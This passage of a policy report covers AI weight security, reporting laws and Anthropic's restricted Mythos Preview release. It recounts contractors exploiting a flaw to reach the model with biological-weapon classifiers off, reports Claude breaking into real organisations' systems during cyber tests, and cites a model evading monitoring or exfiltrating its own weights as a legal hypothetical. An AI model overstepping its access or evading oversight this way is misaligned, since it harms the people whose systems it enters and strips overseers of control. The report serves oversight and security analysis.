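On Anthropic's own schedule, its systems could gain an ability for which it recommends SL4 before it meets its main security goal. The target date for that goal is 1 July 2027, but Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then.

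OpenAI had even less time to strengthen its controls. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened its controls before it was certain, confirmed the Critical ranking on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. That is too little time to redesign a data centre, so unless OpenAI had started well before August, the new protection for Astra's weights must have consisted mostly of software, procedures and equipment it already had.

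The public record of thefts is not much help in judging RAND's security levels or developers' adoption of them. The second *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed theft of weights, but RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND cites press reports about a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The two accounts are compatible if a leak does not count as a theft, but the distinction hardly matters for a tiered system because people outside the permitted group obtain the weights either way.

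Anthropic's published updates on its security goals through 19 October 2026 mention no theft, though a company would probably not announce one there. The lack of a public report is also weak evidence that no state has stolen weights, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years.

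### What a thief can learn without the weights

A developer that prevents every theft of its weights could still lose much of the knowledge that will make its next model good. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems more capable or efficient. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. This is a yearly reduction by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which they round to three.

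At that rate, a thief who obtained a year of a developer's advances could train an equally good model with about a third of the computation. In the earlier example, a saving of that size was enough to bring a model below the diffusion rule's threshold.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but newer models soon overtake the stolen one. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers, who can then use it to improve every model they go on to train. The RAND study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had learned it before publication could have made each of its own later models much more useful.

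Weights have one natural defence, their very large file size, but many insights are tiny. Experts at RAND's 2025 workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all of today's language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call. A hardware limit on outbound data would not prevent such a leak. The researchers identified 44 routes by which insights can escape, six of which have no counterpart in the earlier work on weights. The experts worried most about people: recruited staff, former employees, and researchers who say too much at a conference.

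The study sets out a parallel five-level scale for insights. Its main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the knowledge they need. This quickly hampers research, because researchers do their jobs largely by talking to each other. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, since wide sharing also has benefits. They think a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A government that knew only the level for weights could badly overestimate how much of the company's lead was safe.

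The two kinds of protection also overlap, because someone who steals the weights may learn some of the techniques used to develop them.

### Testing a level against its attacker

SL3 is a prediction about what would happen if ten professionals spent several months and up to $1 million trying to steal the weights, or if a senior researcher tried to take them. Developers mostly publish lists of security measures instead, which seems to be the central weakness in how the industry uses RAND's scale.

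RAND's lists are estimates of the minimum that each level requires, and RAND warned that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that lacks half of the SL3 measures is probably not at SL3, but having all of them doesn't prove that it is. Suppose the developer of Heron, the dangerous model in the earlier example, installs everything on the SL3 list, but two years ago an engineer copied the weights to a test server that nobody has monitored since. The developer can truthfully report every measure, and a lone professional with a few weeks might still steal the weights. As RAND notes, extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defenses against another.

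RAND's lists of security measures include testing. SL3 calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to designs and code and a brief that includes insider threats. At SL4, the company should also try to extract the weights, both manually and with automated methods. But because testing is only one item on a list, a company can report that it hired a team without reporting whether the team reached the weights.

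Anthropic has shown that it can set a goal in terms of results. For its safeguards against misuse, it promised a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. When it compared the two on the same questions, its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Its main goal for weight security, by contrast, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its policy roughly once a year, but says this covers procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes.

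A test of SL3 could follow RAND's definition almost literally. The developer would hire ten experienced professionals with no prior access and give them several months and $1 million. They would try to steal a decoy file that is the same size as the real weights and that the developer stores, copies and loads in the same way. The staff who monitor the network would not know when the test was happening. A second team would start with a senior researcher's account and permissions, because stopping insiders requires different defences from stopping outsiders. That team would also try to run the model with its safeguards off, since an insider can misuse weights without moving them.

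The published result should include the date, the model, and the attackers' budget, time and starting access. It should also include anything the developer put off limits, how far each team got, and how long the defenders took to notice. Developers reasonably worry about helping real attackers, and Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly for this reason. But reporting that ten people failed to reach a decoy in four months reveals little, and a company could withhold the details of a successful attempt until it had fixed the flaw.

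Even a clean result would be limited evidence of security. If five teams each had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that all five would fail is (1 − *p*)^5, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 45%. Five failures are therefore compatible with a sixth team having nearly an even chance. Real attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. RAND puts no percentage on the word "likely" in its definitions, so it is unclear how high the attackers' success rate would have to be for the defences to fail the standard. The most useful findings are probably details such as which defences a team got through and which ones stopped it.

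A realistic test of SL4 would need a government's own hackers, because an SL4 attacker has legal cover and can intercept communications, which no private testing firm can offer. The budget of $10 million would be small for Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round. An SL5 attacker has a thousand specialists, years of preparation and methods that the public doesn't know about, and it is hard to see how anyone could stage that as an exercise. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

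## Reporting duties: what developers must tell governments about weight security

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York require developers to describe their security in writing and to report certain kinds of incidents. They don't require a staged theft, from which a government could learn a good deal more about how well a developer guards its weights. The US federal government had similar reporting requirements for almost 15 months, until President Trump revoked the order that imposed them.

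### Promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the commitment on model weights, in which the companies promised to keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment" and limit access to people whose jobs required it. They also promised an insider-threat detection programme consistent with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets.

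Nobody defined "appropriately secure", and the companies did not promise to report publicly on how they had met their commitment on weights. The commitments also excluded every model the companies already had. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company far behind the leaders therefore had to protect its next improved model, even if it was ordinary by industry standards. There was also no agreed measure of "powerful".

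### A federal duty that lasted 15 months

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of certain AI models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

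The question about possession was useful because a government needs a list of who holds the weights before it can check whether all the holders are permitted. The lower threshold for biology also covered small, specialised models that the export rule of January 2025 would not cover.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to collect this information every quarter. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty ended with the order. The diffusion rule, issued a week earlier, did not replace that duty for weights stored in the United States.

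Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not undo the voluntary commitments. The companies were still promising to guard their weights, but no longer had to tell the federal government how. According to the White House text, they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. It is unclear whether a state law like California's would count as such a regulation.

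### The European Union: naming the attacker

The threshold in the EU's AI Act is a tenth of the American one. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The smaller model in the earlier worked example took 3.6×10^25 operations, so its developer would have had to report it under the Act but not under Executive Order 14110.

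Article 55 requires developers of these models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

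The Act does not specify what "adequate" means. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing the Code, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

Under the Code, each signatory sets a "security goal" that names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. The company must then adopt measures that meet the goal. It describes the goal and the measures to the AI Office in a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

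The Code's approach seems the best of the existing designs because, like RAND's scale, it defines security by which attackers the measures should stop. A regulator can ask whether a company's measures would stop the attackers it named. The weakness is that the company has much of the say over which attackers to name. Anthropic, for example, has signed the Code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. That may be compatible with the Code, which requires a goal for insiders but doesn't specify how capable an insider the company must be able to stop.

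The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A strong open-weight release can therefore relax the commitment, just as it could relax the diffusion rule's controls.

The Code treats the exfiltration of weights, meaning their unauthorised removal from the company's systems, as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower, listing harms such as death, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not stolen weights. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, could therefore argue that it need not report a theft with no visible consequences.

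### California and New York: a published description

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The two laws share most of their definitions. Both cover "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. They reserve the heavier duties for "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

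| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers who must describe their weight security | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, usually above 10^25 operations | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations |
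| Who receives the description | The AI Office | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| When stolen weights are reportable | As a serious cybersecurity breach (under the Code) | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | If the theft results in death or bodily injury |
| Deadline for the first report | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
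| Compulsory outside audit of weight security | No | No | No |

Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. Among other things, the framework must cover the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by staff or outsiders. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these practices. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

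"Unreleased" probably means unpublished, because both laws use "deploy" for making a model available to customers. The weights behind a commercial service like Claude should therefore still count as unreleased.

Neither state sets a minimum level of security. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill does not prescribe "any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company could comply by accurately describing weak protection. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report who possesses the weights, but neither state does. New York requires privately held developers to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. This could reveal a foreign investor, but it would not reveal a copy of the weights in a foreign data centre.

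Both states can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, which makes a voluntary security promise enforceable. Suppose Heron's developer publishes a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights, then lets one engineer make a copy alone. California's attorney general could sue. If the company had promised only "strong access controls", letting one engineer copy the weights alone might not have broken that promise.

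The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, which they were already doing. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments in 12 companies' frameworks made it hard to tell whether the companies had kept them, and they consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. New York's requirement for detail may help if officials enforce it.

The fines are small. California's maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A lawsuit that exposed poor security would probably hurt a company more than the fine. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so.

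### Thefts that nobody has to report

The biggest weakness in both state laws is the definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies Heron's weights in March and the developer finds out in April. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer has no duty under this definition to tell either state. In October the service uses its copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The death is reportable, but only if the developer learns that its stolen model was involved. It probably won't, because it can't see how a stolen copy is used.

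Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline doesn't solve the problem, because it applies only to incidents that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

Under the definition, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable before anyone is hurt, if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that smuggled out its own weights might therefore trigger a report when a spy who stole the same weights would not.

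Lawmakers had some reason to narrow the definition. "Unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and a state office that received hundreds of such reports might overlook the serious one. But lawmakers could have avoided this problem by requiring a report whenever a developer had good reason to believe that a complete copy of the weights had left its control. Such events should be rare, and they are the ones a government would most need to hear about early.

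The deadlines matter less than this definition, though New York's is much shorter. New York gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. California gives them 15 days after they discover the incident. Neither reporting period begins if the developer fails to notice a theft.

Large developers also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. These summaries are relevant to the risk of an unauthorised insider running a model with its safeguards off. However, the developer summarises its own assessment, and neither law requires it to attach access logs.

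### Who reads the description

California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. According to another analysis by the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The RAISE Act, as introduced, would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that an amendment removed this requirement. Both final laws require companies to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but neither sets a minimum amount of outside assessment.

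A developer may redact its published framework to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other reasons. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law expressly lets the state office demand that text, although the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, routinely receives the details of a signatory's weight security.

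In California, the best check on a company may be its own staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law. Its whistleblower section defines these incidents more broadly than the rest of the law does, and includes weight theft that results in property damage or loss. A security engineer who knows that the company ignores its published rules on weights could therefore report this, probably with protection, before anyone outside the company noticed a problem. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

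New York has put more into official oversight. DIGIT, a new office in its Department of Financial Services, administers the law, and large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks and will independently evaluate the safety and security of AI systems.

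A reviewer who has only the framework can find a missing topic or a promise too vague to enforce, but someone has to inspect the servers to find an unmonitored copy of the weights on an old test server. It is not yet clear whether the Binghamton centre will get that access. DIGIT can also write rules for additional reporting, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident, so New York may be able to ask for more information without passing another law.

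Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on paper by adding independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. How much the audits reveal about weight security will depend on whether auditors test the security measures or only check that the company has the documents it promised.

The incident reports are exempt from public records laws in both California and New York, so the public will learn little from them directly. California is to publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Because so few companies are above the threshold, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the published information anonymous.

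### What a disclosure score measures

The White House commitments let researchers study what companies disclose about weight security when no law compels them to. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

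The average company scored 53% overall. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Weight security was the lowest-scoring of the eight commitments.

The study reports an average weight security score of 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers gave full marks on all three weight indicators by default because it does not develop frontier models. With those marks, the 16 companies have 11 of 48 possible points, or 22.9%. Counting Palantir as zero gives 8 of 48, or 16.7%. Leaving it out, which seems fairest, gives 8 of 45, or about 18%. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment on any of these counts, since the next lowest, on outside reporting of flaws, scored 34%.

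Only five companies earned any points for their own practices. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google met one. Anthropic was the only company credited with a programme against insider threats.

Some of the zeros reflect what a company wrote as much as what it did. Anthropic got no point for limiting access to weights, because the policy the researchers cited discussed access management in general without applying it specifically to weights. Salesforce sells services for detecting insider threats, but scored zero on that indicator because nothing showed that it used them to protect its own AI systems. Meta scored zero on all three indicators, although it published the weights of its main models, and a company has no need to guard a file that anyone can download. (It does need to guard the file before publication.)

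Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any evidence, and that fully disclosing how it protects its weights could undermine that protection. A thief with a list of monitored servers, for instance, would know which ones to avoid. But they argue that because at least one company met each indicator, the others could probably say more without helping attackers. This argument seems right for broad facts, such as whether an insider programme exists, but it is less convincing for the details that would show whether the programme works.

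A low score is therefore weak evidence of poor security, because careful companies also have a reason to keep quiet. In an invented example, half of all companies guard their weights well. Of these, 60% publish nothing about their security, compared with 80% of the companies that guard their weights badly. Learning that a company had published nothing would lower the chance that it was secure only from 50% to about 43% (0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8)).

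A high score doesn't show that a developer's weights are secure. OpenAI earned a point for reporting that it had created secure research environments to protect its weights, among other things. The researchers could verify that OpenAI had published the statement, but not how long the environments would withstand an attack by ten professionals.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They call weight security "containment", which covers controls against theft and against a model copying itself out. They group it under risk treatment, along with safeguards against misuse and ways to produce positive evidence that a model is safe. The median company scored 21% on risk treatment, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Neither figure measures weight security separately.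 The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

The new laws will probably raise disclosure scores, because a large developer that publishes nothing about its weights now breaks the law in California. A company could go from zero to one point on a scale like Wang and colleagues' by publishing one general paragraph on access controls, even if it hadn't changed who could copy the weights.

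## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release run by its developer

The disclosure laws leave developers to decide who may use a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided to give its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to very few organisations, with no plan to offer it to the general public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its 7 April announcement, describes a plan for selected organisations to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything as good.

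### The flaws that prompted the restriction

Anthropic had spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's own developers. The company reported thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

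At first, outsiders had to take the total largely on trust, though they could check the examples because the software's maintainers had already patched them. Some support came from Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and patch more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The article also says that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly and perhaps less well.

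Anthropic ranked the model by tested capability, but its announcement gave no score above which it would restrict a model. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a hacking benchmark and judged the difference large enough to justify a restricted release. It could not have settled the question with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no trigger for hacking. The restriction was therefore a judgement about one model, and outsiders had no published threshold to check it against.

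### From about 50 organisations to about 200

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included industries mostly missing from the first, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion but ran the programme itself. Later that month, officials disrupted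 this arrangement by imposing export controls on the successor model, Mythos 5.

Anthropic declined to name the new partners, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, so outsiders could not check them against the criterion. The criterion is also an odd way to decide who gets a restricted model, because it selects organisations by how much harm an attack on them would do. That is a good reason to help them, but it is no evidence that they can keep unauthorised users out. A water company, for example, may badly need Mythos Preview and still have poor password security.

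In June Anthropic dealt with this problem by requiring each new organisation to meet its security requirements before getting access. The April announcement had not mentioned this condition. Anthropic did not list the requirements or explain why it had added them, although a recent case had shown what could go wrong.

The other terms were fairly light. Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source software or staging attacks on their own systems, and to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

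### Use of the model without the weights

Partners sent requests through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Like the bank in the earlier example, they could use the model but did not get a copy of the weights.

Anthropic could therefore still monitor partners and cut off any that broke the terms. A careless partner could give away its access and the answers it had received, but not the weights. The three cloud companies are probably a partial exception, because a model offered through their services presumably runs in their data centres. Keeping the weights safe would then depend on the cloud companies' security as well as Anthropic's.

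Anthropic was not satisfied with its own protection of weights either. In its October 2026 IPO filing, it disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model to strengthen safeguards against theft. The delay lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

### The group that got in on launch day

On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

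One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to a passage from the Bloomberg report quoted by a forum user, Tymoteusz, this person had permission to use Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them. The group combined that access with an educated guess about where the new model was online, based on details of Anthropic's naming habits exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models.

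The group's members hunt for information about unreleased models as a hobby. They reportedly used Mythos Preview to build simple websites and avoided hacking, which Tom's Hardware describes as a way to escape detection. Tech Brew (2026) noted in a headline that they had the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency.

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

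Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gives a fuller account of what is probably the same episode. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises it. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, and the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers help to train models by grading their answers, had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used the key, a secret code that identifies the account making a request, to reach models outside their assigned work.

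The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

Anthropic's account matches Bloomberg's story on the contractors, the month and the two weeks. Bloomberg described a guess at the model's location, while Anthropic described a flaw and a key, but the group could have needed all three. If these were two separate episodes, contractors would have gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model twice by the end of April, which would be worse for the company.

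It is also unclear how many people used the model, exactly when they lost access, and whether anyone else had found the same route. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. That is hard to reconcile with a 90-minute response unless Anthropic learned of the breach only around the time Bloomberg published. A member of the group also claimed to have other unreleased Anthropic models. The August account refers to "models" in the plural, which only weakly supports that claim.

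### Who noticed

Anthropic's monitoring did not find the breach. Anthropic said it learned of it from an outside tip, and Bloomberg reported that someone who knew about the group talked to a journalist. The access had lasted about two weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

One likely reason is that monitoring for misuse is based mainly on what people ask a model to do, and a request to build a website looks harmless whoever sends it. To enforce a tier, the developer also has to check who is asking. Suppose a contractor who has permission to test Wren, the weaker model in the earlier example, types in the address of Heron. The service should refuse even a harmless request and alert someone to the attempt. It is not clear which check failed in Anthropic's case, but a person with permission for some models evidently reached one meant for a short list of organisations.

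Anthropic may also have had little to monitor. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where vendors' workers give feedback on models. A flag intended only for internal use had turned them off, along with logging, so the traffic could be found later only by going back to the raw transcripts. The contractors' route was on the same platforms. It is unclear whether their requests carried the flag, but any that did would have gone unmonitored.

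Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since the details are more embarrassing than anything in Bloomberg's report. It also used another of its models to search all the messages people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and 62 came from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that there was a greater chance of similar problems it didn't know about.

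The finding that nobody took the weights seems credible. A gap in the record of conversations does not weaken it much, because copying a file that large should leave traces elsewhere, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that the group tried. Quick containment was possible only because the group had no copy of the weights.

The episode is less reassuring about intruders who would keep their access secret. Anthropic found out because somebody talked, and hobbyists who collect unreleased models have a reason to talk. A foreign intelligence service using the same route would not have shown a journalist its access. Like the hobbyists, it could have asked for a few websites, while occasionally asking about software it wanted to break into.

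Anthropic's staff have found other problems by searching its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of test transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic published these findings in July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure of its own. Those tests, too, involved an outside company's environment.

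### Contractors outside the list

Project Glasswing formally admitted about 50 organisations in April, but far more people had access to Anthropic's models because they helped to train and test them. Over the 11 months when the classifiers were off, roughly 50,000 people used the feedback platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of that traffic must have gone to models other than Mythos Preview, and most of those people had no access to it. But some did, and they were not on the list of partners.

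The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these workers, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. According to a footnote in the August report, a person who wanted help with a weapon could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at a vendor before April 2026.

This weakness is hard to remove because red-teamers have to use a model before release, often with some safeguards off, to find out what it can do. Outside evaluation makes a developer's safety claims more believable, but each additional evaluator is another possible source of leaked access. METR (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. It still counted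 the theft as a near miss and spent more on security.

The risk of unauthorized use grows with the number of partners. Suppose each partner has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. With 50 partners, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 partners, it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, and good security requirements would lower it, but they would have to cut it to about a quarter to keep the total risk with 200 partners the same as with 50. Each partner also has contractors, whom Anthropic is even less likely to know about.

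Anthropic expects the list to get much longer. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On that view, the restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, and a small leak in the first fortnight did limited damage to that aim. The same leak would matter much more if the aim were to keep a model from a particular country for years.

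In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. An earlier version, which covered only weaker models, required customers to let Anthropic retain their data. If that requirement still applies, Anthropic can review an account's past requests once it has reason to suspect the account, though in April 2026 that reason had to come from outside the company.

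## The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic, June 2026

Anthropic chose the Project Glasswing partners itself, but for 18 days in June 2026 it needed a government licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement in an is-informed letter, a private notice that subjects one company to licensing without a published rule.

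Officials had considered export controls a few weeks earlier. Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and the government worried about partners with close links to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic revoked the company's access and officials held off on the controls, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026).

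### Three letters

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick's first letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence to export either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that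 evening, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government that Sunday to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

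| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person, anywhere | Licence needed for any foreign person, anywhere |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Read literally, the second letter let a French researcher at Anthropic use Mythos 5 without a licence but required one for Fable 5, which is the same model with a hacking screen added.

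### Withdrawn, but easy to reimpose

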